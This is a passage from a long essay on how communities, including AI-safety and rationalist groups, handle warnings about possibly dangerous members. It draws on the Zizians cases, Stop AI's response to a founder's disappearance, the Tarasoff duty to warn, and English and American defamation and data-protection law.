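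In effect this is a small private register that nobody has to report to or search. It misses anything people told only a friend, a group house or another organisation. It also doesn't help employers who have never heard of the team, and many AI safety organisations have little connection with effective altruism. Some employers who know of the team may not want to tell CEA whom they are about to hire. Confidentiality also limits what the team can tell employers. It may be able to advise against someone but not explain why, and a cautious employer will probably then choose another candidate.

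The person who loses the job is worse off than a barred carer or an aid worker with a finding against them. The carer usually hears in advance, and the aid worker can comment on the statement, but someone like "Steve", whom Wise barred without giving reasons, can't answer a report he hasn't seen. He can ask the team what it holds about him, and data-protection law may sometimes oblige it to tell him. It would help if the team told employers whether it was passing on a finding, a complaint the person had answered, or one nobody had tested. The aid agencies' form is limited to findings and open investigations for much the same reason.

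Public posts reach people whom informal warnings and private checks miss, including newcomers who search for a name online. Pace's post about Nonlinear, CFAR's account of Brent Dill and a 2023 LessWrong alert about Ziz, from whom the Zizians take their name, all reached readers whom no organiser could have identified in advance. Such posts don't determine how those readers respond, and Dill was still welcomed elsewhere.

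This route is hardest for complainants who would be recognisable from the details, or who can't risk a lawsuit. Pace did the work for Alice and Chloe, but most complainants won't find a volunteer to do it for them.

The accused person can at least read and answer a public post. But Nonlinear's full reply came three months after the accusations, and people who had read the first post in September had no particular reason to return in December. A forum can reduce this problem by linking to the reply at the top of the original post and marking any claim the writer has corrected or withdrawn.

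## Acting when violence seems possible

Someone in danger needs a warning the same day, while a forum can correct a mistaken accusation months later. People who fear violence may therefore tell the police before they raise the concern with the person they suspect, which changes the usual order of an inquiry. To be fair to that person, they need to prefer steps that do little damage if the fear is mistaken, and to describe accurately what they know.

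People who fear an attack have roughly five choices, and they can take several at once.

| Choice | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep in contact | The person still answers, and nobody seems to be in immediate danger | A friend mistakes calm for safety, or faces the danger alone |
| Ask for a welfare check or crisis care | The person seems suicidal or out of touch with reality, or has vanished | In many places armed police do the checking |
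| Tell the police | There has been an assault, a threat, a weapon or a plan | Officers do nothing without a crime, or arrive expecting a gunman |
| Warn possible targets | The person has named someone, or the likely target is obvious | A vague warning frightens people without helping them |
| Warn the public | Nobody can find the person or list the people at risk | Nobody can take it back if it is wrong |

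Only the police can search a home or arrest someone, but American officers come armed. The Washington Post, which has counted fatal police shootings since 2015, found signs of mental illness in about a fifth of the people killed. A caller can lower the risk by telling the dispatcher whether anyone has seen a weapon and whether the person is ill.

In California the police, relatives, housemates and some colleagues can also ask a judge for a gun violence restraining order, which bars a person from having or buying guns. In 2019 Garen Wintemute and colleagues described 21 cases in which someone sought an order because they feared a mass shooting. None of the 21 people subject to the orders had carried one out by the time of the study, though nobody knows how many would have without the order.

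### The Zizians before the first deaths

Outsiders named the Zizians after Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to join the effective altruism and rationalist movements. Six people died between 2022 and 2025 in events linked to the group. Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. According to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), her lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

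In *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character*, Gwen Danielson recalls meeting LaSota at LessWrong meetups in Berkeley in 2016. In January 2017 LaSota moved onto Danielson's sailboat and paid the docking fees. The two then planned a small fleet of boats as cheap housing for people working on AI safety.

CFAR's staff also came to know LaSota, and some found her beliefs and behaviour strange. She believed, for example, that the two halves of a brain could have different genders and values, and that one half could be good and the other evil. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to its events.

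At that stage the staff knew of odd theories and uncomfortable encounters, but nothing that would have interested the police. In 2018 someone in LaSota's circle died by suicide. An anonymous critic blamed a form of sleep deprivation that the group practised, and LaSota later wrote that the person had practised it incorrectly. Whoever was right, friends had reason to ask the group's other members how they were sleeping and whether they wanted to leave.

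In November 2019, LaSota, Danielson, Emma Borhanian and Alexander Leatham turned up in masks at a reunion of CFAR workshop alumni at a camp in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco. Armed police came after a report that one of the four had a gun. They found no gun but arrested all four.

People still dispute who made that report and why. Danielson describes a "peaceful but annoying" protest at which she had hoped to give talks, and believes the call was a deliberate false report meant to send a SWAT team to the protest. In the other account, staff at the camp, where schoolchildren were also staying, called the police because masked strangers were blocking the way out, and a frightened caller mistakenly thought one of them was armed.

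Calling the police was reasonable if people could not get out. The mention of a gun made the call far more dangerous, and a caller who was only guessing about the gun should have told the dispatcher so. It might have helped afterwards if someone both sides trusted had established who made the call and exactly what they said, because the grievance lasted for years. Danielson has also sued over what she describes as sexual assault and torture by the police.

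The prosecution took more than five years. By Danielson's account, the court found no basis for a trial on the two most serious charges, and the rest of the case became a misdemeanour. She pleaded no contest to trespassing, conspiracy, wearing a mask and resisting arrest. She regrets what she did but maintains that she broke no law.

### Vallejo and Pennsylvania

Some of the group moved into trailers and converted trucks on a lot in Vallejo, a city north-east of San Francisco. The owner, Curtis Lind, had met them at a harbour where he kept a boat. During the pandemic they allegedly stopped paying rent. After Lind sued, one of them allegedly drew a knife, and Lind began to carry a pistol.

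Lind said that several people attacked him on 15 November 2022 when he came to fix a water leak. They stabbed him repeatedly, ran a sword through him and blinded him in one eye. Lind, who was 80, shot two of them and killed Borhanian.

Lind and his tenants knew about the knife, while CFAR's staff knew about the masks and the theories but had no particular reason to know about a rent dispute in another city. The best chance of preventing this attack was probably a local, practical precaution. A landlord whose tenant has drawn a knife can ask the police to come with him, or send somebody else to fix the leak.

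Three months earlier, Borhanian had reported that LaSota had drowned. But on the day of the attack, police spoke to LaSota at the lot and did not charge her. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reports that authorities now allege she faked her death to evade the 2019 charges. If officers in Vallejo had exchanged information with Sonoma County, they might at least have revived the older case.

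On 31 December 2022, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko at their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. Their daughter Michelle had been estranged from them for about a year and had become close to LaSota during 2022. The district attorney says Rita had texted Michelle a few hours before the shooting to say she was sorry for the rift and got no answer.

Police questioned Michelle Zajko in Vermont, where she lived. A few weeks later they found her at a hotel near her parents' home with LaSota and another associate, Daniel Blank. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that this was days after the funeral. Officers briefly detained Zajko and Blank, and charged LaSota with hindering the investigation. After a court released LaSota on bail, she stopped appearing for hearings.

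Police in two states had now come across LaSota while investigating three violent deaths. That is not evidence that she killed anyone, but a court that knew about the reported drowning had good reason to doubt that she would return for a hearing.

### The alert of 2023

While LaSota was still in custody in Pennsylvania, an anonymous writer published a warning, and someone else copied its opening onto LessWrong. The writer listed the drowning report, the fight in Vallejo and the Pennsylvania investigation, and cited blog posts in which LaSota had called for the deaths of several kinds of people. Danielson answers that LaSota's harshest positions concerned a very small number of extreme people, such as those who openly wanted to destroy the world.

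The alert was careful in ways that others could copy. Its writer said they knew of no concrete plan for further violence. They separated what they had seen in records from what they had inferred, included points in LaSota's favour and promised to correct mistakes. They gave an email address and an anonymous form for information, and asked for even minor facts because several might fit together. They also asked readers to consider what to do if the writer's best guesses were wrong.

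Even so, the alert grouped Danielson with LaSota's close associates, although she says she had left the group in March 2022 and moved across the country. She has since had to explain to people in the community that she was not involved in the killings. Anyone who publishes an alert like this also risks a defamation suit.

The alert was most useful to meetup organisers. Those who already knew about LaSota were keeping her out, and anyone could send the link to organisers who did not know. It was less useful to most of the forum's readers, who never go to meetups. When members later reviewed the posts of 2023, one argued against honouring the alert because there would be little reason to read it in 2025 unless LaSota was back in the news, which happened soon afterwards.

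The alert was also unlikely to reach the people most at risk. Lind was due to be an important witness against the two people charged over the attack on him, and the most obvious way to protect him was through the court. California allows lawyers to examine an elderly or endangered witness on video before a trial. If the defendants' friends know the testimony is on record, they have less to gain by killing the witness.

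### January 2025

On 14 January 2025, federal agents in northern Vermont began occasional surveillance of Ophelia Bauckholt and Teresa Youngblut. A hotel employee had reported that they wore black tactical clothing and that one was openly carrying a gun. The agents approached them, but the two would say little except that they were looking for property to buy.

On 17 January somebody stabbed Lind to death outside his lot in Vallejo. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, and allege that he killed Lind to stop him from testifying. Snyder and Youngblut had applied for a marriage licence two months earlier.

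Three days later, a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, stopped Bauckholt and Youngblut's car. A government database wrongly listed the visa of Bauckholt, a German citizen, as expired. Prosecutors allege that Youngblut drew a handgun and fired at the agents, and that Bauckholt tried to draw one too. Maland and Bauckholt died, and Youngblut was wounded.

Agents in Vermont knew that Bauckholt and Youngblut were armed, detectives in California knew that somebody had murdered Lind, a witness, and friends of the pair knew that both had cut off contact, one in late 2023 and the other in May 2024. Nobody seems to have had all three pieces of information before the traffic stop, which came only three days after Lind's death.

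Friends could have done something earlier, but not much. An adult may legally stop answering messages and, in Vermont, carry a gun openly. If friends knew that two more people had disappeared into LaSota's circle, the alert would have been a natural place to report it. Such a report might have led federal agents to plan the stop differently.

Public information did help a month later. On 15 February the Associated Press published a long account of the six deaths. The next day a landowner in western Maryland, James Broadwater, told the state police that strangers in black were living in trucks near his home. According to WHYY, a dispatcher mentioned the article to the trooper, Brandon Jeffries, so he insisted on identifying the strangers before they left. They were LaSota, Zajko and Blank, and Jeffries arrested all three. No further deaths have been linked to the group, though nobody can know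 whether the arrests prevented any.

### Whether the break came too late

People who knew the group disagree about whether the community should have shut it out sooner or treated it more gently. Salamon wanted LaSota out of the fellowship, but the committee overruled her. An earlier and firmer break would have left LaSota with less status and fewer introductions, which might have made recruiting harder. A CFAR employee told a reporter that LaSota recruited vulnerable and isolated trans women.

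But Danielson says most of the people who later made the news seem to have joined after she left in 2022. If she is right, they were not recruited at CFAR's events. By then the community's organisations had shunned the group for more than two years. Anyone could read LaSota's blog, and event organisers could not take it down.

Danielson thinks the community made things worse. She describes harassment, public attacks and death threats after the reunion, and writes that LaSota had been much kinder before then. She thinks LaSota then lost faith in almost everyone who was not vegan. Danielson's recovery began after she left. She was homeless for a time, then settled in a small town where meat-eaters were kind to her for no selfish reason she could find. Their kindness did not fit the theory of human nature she had shared with LaSota.

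Her account deserves weight because she was there, but she is also defending an old friend and her own reputation. She lists several other causes of LaSota's change, including the arrests, the threats, distress about factory farming and the ideas of another member of the group, so even if she is right, we can't separate the effect of exclusion from the effects of the others. Danielson was treated the same way and didn't go on to hurt anyone.

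The two views conflict less than they appear to. Danielson's complaint is mostly about the call to the police and the abuse that followed, and an organiser could have refused LaSota entry without either. CFAR had good reason to keep out someone whose behaviour worried its staff. One or two old friends could still have kept writing to each member of the group, as Brennan advises, which might have made it easier for someone to leave, as Danielson did.

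### Where the prosecutions stand

By December 2026 no court had convicted anyone of any of the killings. A border agent shot Bauckholt, so the murder cases concern the other five deaths. They include Borhanian's, although Lind shot her, on the theory that her companions' attack led to her death.

| Event | Defendant | Main charges | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Lind, 2022 | Suri Dao, Alexander Leatham | Murder of Borhanian, attack on Lind | Postponed repeatedly; trial due in January 2027 |
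| Killing of the Zajkos, 2022 | Michelle Zajko | Murder, burglary, conspiracy | Charged on 24 June 2026 |
| Pennsylvania hotel, 2023 | Ziz LaSota | Obstruction, disorderly conduct | Warrant still active in June 2025 |
| Killing of Lind, 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Murder | Awaiting trial |
| Killing of Maland, 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | Murder | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |
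| Guns used in Vermont | Michelle Zajko | Lying to a gun dealer | No progress beyond the complaint by February 2026 |
| Maryland arrests, 2025 | LaSota, Zajko, Daniel Blank | Trespassing, gun and drug offences | Trial postponed to June 2026; charges still pending late that month |
| Maryland arrests, federal case | Ziz LaSota | Having guns as a fugitive | Pleaded not guilty; will represent herself |

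Dao's lawyer told the Associated Press that his client is not guilty and that hearings on fitness to stand trial had halted the case. Zajko denies killing her parents and has suggested in a court filing that her father may have shot her mother and then himself. The district attorney believes she did not act alone. He acknowledged that there is still no "smoking gun", according to Barmann (2026), in *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering*. Zajko claims that the authorities framed Youngblut and arrested the Maryland group to stop them from clearing Youngblut's name. In September 2026, the Vermont case had its first hearing in over a year, on the exchange of evidence.

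In Maryland, Blank's lawyer argued that he "should not be detained because of the company in which he was arrested". The Star Tribune (2026) reported that Blank left jail in February 2026 on $15,000 bail, provided that he live alone and wear a GPS tracker. LaSota and Zajko stayed in custody.

In March LaSota's lawyer asked for a competency evaluation in the federal case. He told the judge that she could not follow the proceedings and had accused a judge of belonging to an organised crime ring, according to CP24 (2026). LaSota said she wanted to represent herself, and the judge ordered the evaluation. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported on 12 November that she would represent herself, which a judge can allow only if the defendant is competent to stand trial.

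### Stop AI in November 2025

The Zizians' story unfolded over nine years, and no single body was responsible for responding to them. Stop AI, a small protest group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, had less than a week to deal with one of its own founders.

According to PauseAI US, its leaders would not let Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter carry out illegal protests, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, so the two founded Stop AI. PauseAI US requires its volunteers to sign a commitment to nonviolence and checks protest signs for anything that could look like a threat. These rules protect its own events but could not restrain Kirchner after he left.

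Stop AI said that in the week of 17 November 2025, Kirchner assaulted a member who had refused to give him access to the group's money. He also made statements renouncing nonviolence, and the victim feared that he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group blocked his access to the money, expelled him and told the police about its concerns.

Members met him later on the day of the assault. They say he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. They did not believe he was an immediate threat, or that he had a weapon or could get one. They were still in touch with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November. On Friday morning they found his home in West Oakland unlocked, with no sign of him.

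Stop AI then alerted security staff at the major American AI companies. Just before 11 a.m. the San Francisco police received a call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices. WIRED reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside that afternoon, circulated three images of the man and advised people to take off their badges when they left. A senior member of the security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity". Hours before the incident, the man had posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He did not immediately respond to WIRED.

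Blocking the money was a good first step, since it was quick and easy to reverse, and it may have kept him from buying a weapon. Meeting him the same day was also sensible. The judgement that followed was weaker, because it was made by colleagues who had just been through an assault and presumably hoped that he would recover. His apology was reassuring, but within days he had also hit someone, rejected a principle he used to hold and lost his place in a group he had founded.

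Given those changes, a threat assessment team would have seen him in person every day and asked who could stay with him. It might also have asked the police to seek a gun violence restraining order while he could still be found. Stop AI has not said publicly when it first told the police, so outsiders can't tell whether officers had days or only a morning to act.

The expulsion is harder to judge. A group committed to nonviolence can't keep an organiser who has assaulted a member, and the victim should not have had to work beside him. But expulsion can remove much of what still restrains a person. Stop AI reduced that danger by staying in touch with him. It could have immediately suspended him from every role and announced a permanent decision when he was calmer, though nobody knows whether this would have kept him from leaving.

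After Kirchner vanished, Stop AI quickly told the people who needed to know, but its warning seems to have become more alarming as people passed it on. The victim had feared that Kirchner might get a weapon. A police recording described by WIRED contains an allegation that he may already have bought weapons, and OpenAI wrote to staff that he was interested in physically harming employees. Stop AI wrote that it knew of no specific threat. Some of these differences may come from information that only the police had. A group in this position can limit the distortion by writing a short statement of who heard what, in which words, and sending it unchanged to everyone.

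Stop AI also published a statement that named Kirchner. Naming him may have been justified, because nobody could find him or list everyone he might approach, but it permanently linked his name to a fear of violence when nobody had charged him with anything. The statement ended with a message to him, "you haven't yet crossed a line you can't come back from", followed by "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win."

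A commenter on the EA Forum called the slogan inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid that Kirchner, a co-founder of the group, might hurt them. The commenter also objected to the group's reassurance, because Kirchner's time working on AI issues "has to be over". Another commenter replied that the group presumably meant only that he had not yet seriously hurt anyone.

The first criticism is right, because a warning to possible victims should not include a campaign slogan, especially one about winning. The reassurance is easier to defend. A man who believes his life is already ruined may see less reason to hold back, and the group had no private way to reach him. The group could have told him that he would never organise for Stop AI again and that people would still help him if he called.

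No one attacked OpenAI that day, and no one has publicly confirmed the report about weapons. Kirchner was still missing in December 2025. The lack of an attack doesn't prove that the alarm was unnecessary or that it prevented anything. Given what the group knew on Friday morning, the risk justified a few hours indoors for OpenAI's staff.

### Duties to warn

Stop AI chose to warn the companies. In some circumstances the law requires a warning, and the best-known rule comes from a case at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1969 a student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further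 action to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim, such as by warning them or telling the police. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a victim they could reasonably identify. Many other states adopted some form of duty, while others only permit therapists to warn.

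A dissenting judge predicted that the duty would lead to more violence, because patients who could not count on secrecy would avoid treatment or hide what they were thinking. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in a 2014 study. States had adopted their rules at different times, so he could compare how their homicide rates changed after adoption. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. He suggested this may be because patients say less or stay away, and because therapists avoid patients who seem dangerous.

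The explanation is plausible, but the estimate is hard to accept at face value. If people who are in therapy, or would be without the law, commit 5 of every 100 homicides, the law would have to double that number to raise the total by 5%. American homicide rates also rose and fell steeply in the decades when states were adopting these rules, for reasons such as the crack trade, so a duty adopted in a violent decade could appear to have caused homicides that had other causes. Economists have since found that this type of comparison can mislead when a law's effect changes over time.

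However, in a 1996 study by Renée Binder and Dale McNiel, most trainee psychiatrists who had given warnings thought the warning had done little harm to their relationship with the patient or had even helped it. But they could report only on their own patients, not on people who never came for treatment.

The Tarasoff ruling does not bind a housemate or a volunteer who runs a forum, but a community contact faces the same choice between keeping a confidence and warning someone. A narrow exception to confidentiality, for serious threats against a person she can identify, would have covered Poddar but would apply to few of the people who usually confide in her. Telling only the police was not enough in Tarasoff's case, so the contact should also ask who will tell the person at risk.

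### Companies that watch activists

Possible targets can also identify threats themselves. OpenAI told staff that the man had previously been at its San Francisco offices, according to WIRED. Its security team may have kept a record of him from earlier protests or assembled one that morning with help from Stop AI or the police. The company had reason to pay attention to protesters, some of whom had been arrested in February 2025 after locking its front doors. The 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home gave companies a stronger reason to do so.

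The objection is that such monitoring discourages lawful protest. Someone who expects a company to photograph them may stay at home, especially if they hope to work in AI or are in the country on a visa. There is some evidence that people act differently when they think they are being watched. Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after the press revealed American mass surveillance in June 2013. He studied reading rather than protest, but joining a protest exposes a person more than reading an article does.

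Monitoring is also likely to flag many harmless people, because serious violence is so rare among those being monitored. A company could avoid much of this by keeping files only on people who have threatened someone, committed violence or tried to reach an employee at home, and by deleting all other files after each event. It could also give protest groups a named security contact. Stop AI had to work out for itself how to contact several companies on a Friday morning. Members of a group may also hesitate to call a company if they expect it to put them all on a list.

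## Legal liability for speaking and for staying silent

A person named in a warning may sue whoever gave it, and a later victim may sue whoever kept quiet. Organisers tend to fear the first suit more, because the accused person is already angry with them and they don't yet know who a later victim might be. Each risk depends on what people said, whom they told and where they live, since the law differs between England and the United States and among American states. Anyone with a real case needs a local lawyer.

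### What a defamation claim requires

Defamation is a false statement to a third party that damages someone's reputation. In Washington state, the person suing must prove that the statement was false, was not privileged, and caused harm, and that the speaker was at fault. English law is less favorable to the speaker.

| Question | England | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove whether it was true? | The speaker, who must show it was substantially true | Usually the person suing, who must show it was false |
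| Does it matter how careful the speaker was? | Only for some defences | Yes. A private person must usually show carelessness; a public figure must show that the speaker knew it was false or seriously doubted it |
| How much harm is enough? | Serious harm to reputation | Varies by state; courts often presume harm from an accusation of crime |
| Is an opinion safe? | Yes, if it indicates its basis and an honest person could hold it on the facts | Yes, unless it implies a false fact |
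| Can a court end a weak suit early? | A special procedure covers only speech about economic crime | In most states, often with the loser paying the speaker's legal fees |

The last row concerns suits that people bring mainly to silence a critic. American laws against these suits generally protect speech on matters of public interest, but it is often unclear whether a private email between two organisers qualifies as such speech.

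Naming the source of an accusation does not remove the legal risk of repeating it. Someone who writes "Anna says he assaulted her" may have to defend the claim as if it were their own.

Qualified privilege is a defence to defamation claims over statements made in good faith to people with a legitimate interest in hearing them. In England it protects even false statements, including those of an honest speaker who was hasty or gullible. A speaker who acts with malice loses it, which usually means they didn't believe the statement or didn't care whether it was true. A speaker can also lose it by telling people who had no need to know. American states have similar rules, though malice is easier to prove in some of them.

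Complaints to the police have stronger protection. In England, a person can't be sued for defamation over such a complaint, even a malicious one, though a false report can be a crime. California withdraws the protection if the person who made the report knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

### References and private warnings

An answer to a reference request is usually the easiest statement to defend. In March 2021 a recruiter pressed a church school in Watford for two former teachers' dates of employment and asked whether there had been any safeguarding issues. The school replied that there had been "some safeguarding issues", and another school withdrew its job offers to the teachers, who sued. No one had made a safeguarding finding against them while they worked at the church school, and a previous head had praised them in references that were missing from the files.

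In *Ann-Marie Janice Smith v Pastor John Charles Surridge & Ors*, teachers who sued over a job reference lost on every claim. The High Court judge, Saini (2025), ruled that privilege covered the reference because the head had answered only what the recruiter asked and honestly believed his answer. The judge also found the reference substantially true on two of the four issues he considered. One was that the teachers had not checked how a 15-year-old pupil on crutches would get home from an evening at Parliament.

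Honest belief would not have protected the head if the reference had been false and careless. Under a 1994 House of Lords ruling, an English employer owes former staff reasonable care when writing their references, and qualified privilege is no defence to a negligence claim. The head avoided liability partly because he had worked conscientiously through what Saini called a "chaotic system of record-keeping". Even so, the case took six days of hearings and ended almost four years after he sent the reference.

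If an organiser volunteers a warning without being asked, an English court would consider whether she had a legal, moral or social duty to give it, and whether the listener had a matching duty or interest in hearing it. Telling the host of next week's retreat that a guest groped someone at her own retreat would probably meet this test, but telling a friend who doesn't run events probably would not. Courts in most American states ask whether the speaker and listener share a common interest. It is unsettled how far a common interest extends in a decentralised community, where two organisers may share guests and ideas but have no common employer or formal agreement.

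Since 2024, California has given extra protection to people who describe their own experience of sexual assault, harassment or discrimination without malice. If they defeat a defamation suit, they can recover their legal fees and damages of three times the harm the suit caused them. The law does not clearly cover an organiser who passes on their account.

### Lists shared among hosts

A list carries more risk than a single warning because it reaches people who may never meet the person on it. In 2005 Jane Clift complained to Slough council about a man who had threatened her in a public garden. She argued with the official who took her call, and wrote that she would have attacked the official if they had been near each other. The council put Clift on its Violent Persons Register for 18 months, emailed 66 people about her, and circulated the register to as many as 150.

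Clift sued Slough Borough Council for libel. The jury rejected the council's defence that the entry about her was true, but found no malice. The trial judge ruled that privilege covered emails to staff who were likely to deal with Clift, but not emails to children's services or to outside bodies such as the refuse contractor. The jury awarded her £12,000. In *Clift v Slough Borough Council*, Ward (2010) agreed with the trial judge in the Court of Appeal, writing that "ill-considered and indiscriminate disclosure is bound to be disproportionate" and that administrative difficulty was no excuse.

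The ruling depended on the council's duties as a public authority, so private bodies have more freedom to issue warnings. Ward contrasted it with an earlier case in which the Bar Council, the barristers' professional body, had written to barristers across the profession and wrongly said that some people instructing them were not solicitors. Privilege protected the letter, although it went to about ten thousand people, because the Bar Council had an established relationship with the recipients and was writing about its proper business.

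Event hosts are private too, but forty of them in a chat group probably do not have an established relationship of this kind. They would be in a stronger position if they agreed in writing on the list's purpose and who may use it. Letting hosts look up only one applicant at a time would also help, because they would not read about people who have not applied to their event.

### Public posts

Qualified privilege rarely covers a post that anyone can read. England has a separate defence for publication on a matter of public interest, which Oxford University Press lists among the main changes in the Defamation Act 2013. The writer must have reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest. Courts usually look at what the writer did to check the facts and whether the writer asked the accused person for their side.

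The closest American example is DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas that publicly names some of the people it bans. In February 2022 it announced that it had banned Christopher Hadnagy, who ran a popular part of the event, after several reports that he had broken its code of conduct. The notice did not say what he had done. Hadnagy said that readers widely assumed the misconduct was sexual. He sued for defamation that August (Hetzner, 2022).

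A Pennsylvania court dismissed Hadnagy's case against DEF CON because it had no jurisdiction, and he filed again in Nevada. The case then moved to Washington state, where DEF CON won in May 2025 without a trial. By then, former employees and others had given evidence of sexual remarks, bullying and angry outbursts. Hadnagy had denied misconduct and called his accusers disgruntled former staff, but the judge found that he had offered no evidence to contradict them.

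DEF CON did not know most of this when it published the notice. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) still allowed DEF CON to rely on the evidence because the conduct predated publication. Neither of the main precedents Hadnagy cited had decided this question, so courts elsewhere may disagree.

An organiser should not plan on being rescued in this way. A friend of Hadnagy's who had tried to mediate strongly urged DEF CON's founder to clarify the notice. DEF CON could have prevented much of the speculation by writing "We banned him for bullying former staff", if the evidence supported that at the time. Its director of sales made things worse by comparing Hadnagy to Harvey Weinstein on Reddit while the suit was under way. A gatekeeper that publishes a careful notice should ask its staff not to add to it.

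A forum that hosts a post usually faces less legal risk than the person who wrote it. American federal law protects websites from most liability for what their users write. In England, a site has a defence if it did not write the post, but it may lose that defence if the author is anonymous and the site ignores a complaint.

### The threatened suit over Nonlinear

Shortly before Ben Pace published his post about Nonlinear, its founders wrote in an email that they intended to sue him and Lightcone for libel if he published it as it stood. The email also asked, in bold, for a week to provide evidence. The founders later said they meant to sue only if he published without seeing that evidence. Others read the email as a threat to sue unless he removed the disputed claims. Nonlinear did not sue.

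Many people on the forums thought Nonlinear's threat to sue was unacceptable, whatever it meant. One wrote that it had cut their sympathy for Nonlinear by about 98%. Even a hopeless suit can take years and cost more than a volunteer earns, so a threat to sue can easily deter people from warning others about whoever made it.

Others defended the founders, arguing that a court might have been the only place where the founders could make someone examine their documents, and that a community can mistreat its members more freely if it shuns them for going to court. A commenter gave the example of the Amish, who traditionally avoid lawsuits. The argument seems right to me as an objection to a general taboo on suing. But a threat to sue also frightens sources who have done nothing wrong, so it is better to send the evidence first.

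The careful wording of *Sharing information about Nonlinear* would have helped against a lawsuit, but less than the post's defenders assumed when they argued that it would have defeated one. The post attributed many claims to Alice or Chloe, gave Pace's confidence in some of his conclusions as probabilities, and included a paraphrase of the founders' side that one of them had called a "good summary". However, attribution does not excuse a false claim, and a stated probability can still imply a fact.

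Much would have depended on whether a court considered the founders private people or public figures in their field. As private people, they would have had to show only that Pace was careless, and his refusal to wait a week for documents would have been useful evidence. As public figures, they would have had to prove that he knew a claim was false or seriously doubted it. Under American case law, failing to investigate does not prove that by itself, though deliberately avoiding the truth can. After publication, the founders asked readers in *When might we see a more detailed response from Nonlinear?* to keep an open mind until the founders could produce contracts, receipts and chat histories.

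### Keeping allegations on file

British data protection law covers any organisation that keeps complaints about identifiable people on a computer or in an organised file. It does not cover purely personal messages between friends. The organisation needs a lawful reason to hold a complaint, must keep it reasonably accurate and secure, and should delete it when it no longer serves its purpose. Stricter rules apply to information about health, sex life and alleged crimes, though organisations may use it for some purposes, such as preventing unlawful acts or protecting children and adults at risk. The European Union has similar rules.

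The organisation should normally tell the accused person that it holds information about him, but there are exceptions, such as when telling him would hinder the detection of a crime. He can ask for a copy of the information, and the organisation usually has a month to respond. It can withhold details that would identify a complainant if the complainant does not consent and disclosing them would be unreasonable. It can also withhold a confidential reference for a job or volunteer post, even though the reference may be the reason he was rejected.

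Contacts therefore need to write notes they could defend if the accused person read them. "Priya says Tom messaged her nine times after she asked him to stop" is better than "Tom is a predator". A contact should not promise absolute secrecy, because a court can order an organisation to hand over its files.

The United States has no general equivalent. California's privacy law applies mainly to larger businesses and not to most charities. But a federal law on background checks covers groups that regularly collect information about people and supply it to employers, and it can apply even if they do so on a cooperative, nonprofit basis. The law gives people the right to see and dispute their files. Volunteers who want employers to use a shared list should ask a lawyer about this law before they start, since it wasn't written with such lists in mind.

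### When silence leads to liability

Neither country generally holds people liable for failing to protect a stranger from somebody else. The exceptions depend on a relationship, such as the one between therapist and patient in the Tarasoff case, or on control over the dangerous person or the place.

Employers face the clearest risk of liability. In most American states, an employer is liable for negligent hiring if it knew, or should have found out, that someone was unfit for a job in a way that put others at risk, and the person then caused that kind of harm. Negligent retention means keeping such a person after warning signs appear, and negligent supervision means failing to watch them properly. A victim has to show what a reasonable check would have revealed, so an employer that ignored a complaint is in a much weaker legal position than one that never heard a rumour.

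A former employer is usually safer giving no reference than giving one that leaves out serious complaints. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials had warmly recommended an administrator despite allegedly knowing of complaints about sexual misconduct, and a student at his next school said that he had molested her. The California Supreme Court ruled that she could sue the officials. They had no duty to write a reference, but once they did, they could not mislead the reader in a way that put children in foreseeable danger. This encourages employers to confirm only dates of employment, which avoids suits over both negative and misleadingly positive references but gives the next employer no warning.

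English employers must take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment of their staff. The investigator in Frances Lorenz's appeal found that CEA had not done so. Lorenz, writing as Fran, says she then accepted compensation in return for not bringing legal claims, so no tribunal ruled on the question. Parliament has since passed a law, due to take effect in October 2026, that raises the duty to "all reasonable steps" and makes employers liable when outsiders, such as conference guests, harass staff, though it does not protect the guests.

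A guest or volunteer who sues an organiser usually has to show that the organiser controlled the danger. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued the sport's governing body and the US Olympic Committee. California's courts let the claim against the governing body proceed because it could control which coaches took part in its competitions. They dismissed the claim against the committee, which could influence the governing body but had no such relationship with the coach or the athletes.

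In a 2023 case about a Jehovah's Witnesses elder who had raped a member of his congregation at his home, the UK Supreme Court accepted that his role was similar to employment. It still ruled that the organisation was not liable, because the rape was not closely enough connected with his work as an elder. A conference is therefore more likely to be liable for harm done by a mentor it chose and kept despite complaints than for harm between two guests who met there and went to somebody's flat. Liability is much less certain in cases between these two, such as harm at an unofficial afterparty that the conference advertised.

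### Trustees and the Oxfam inquiry

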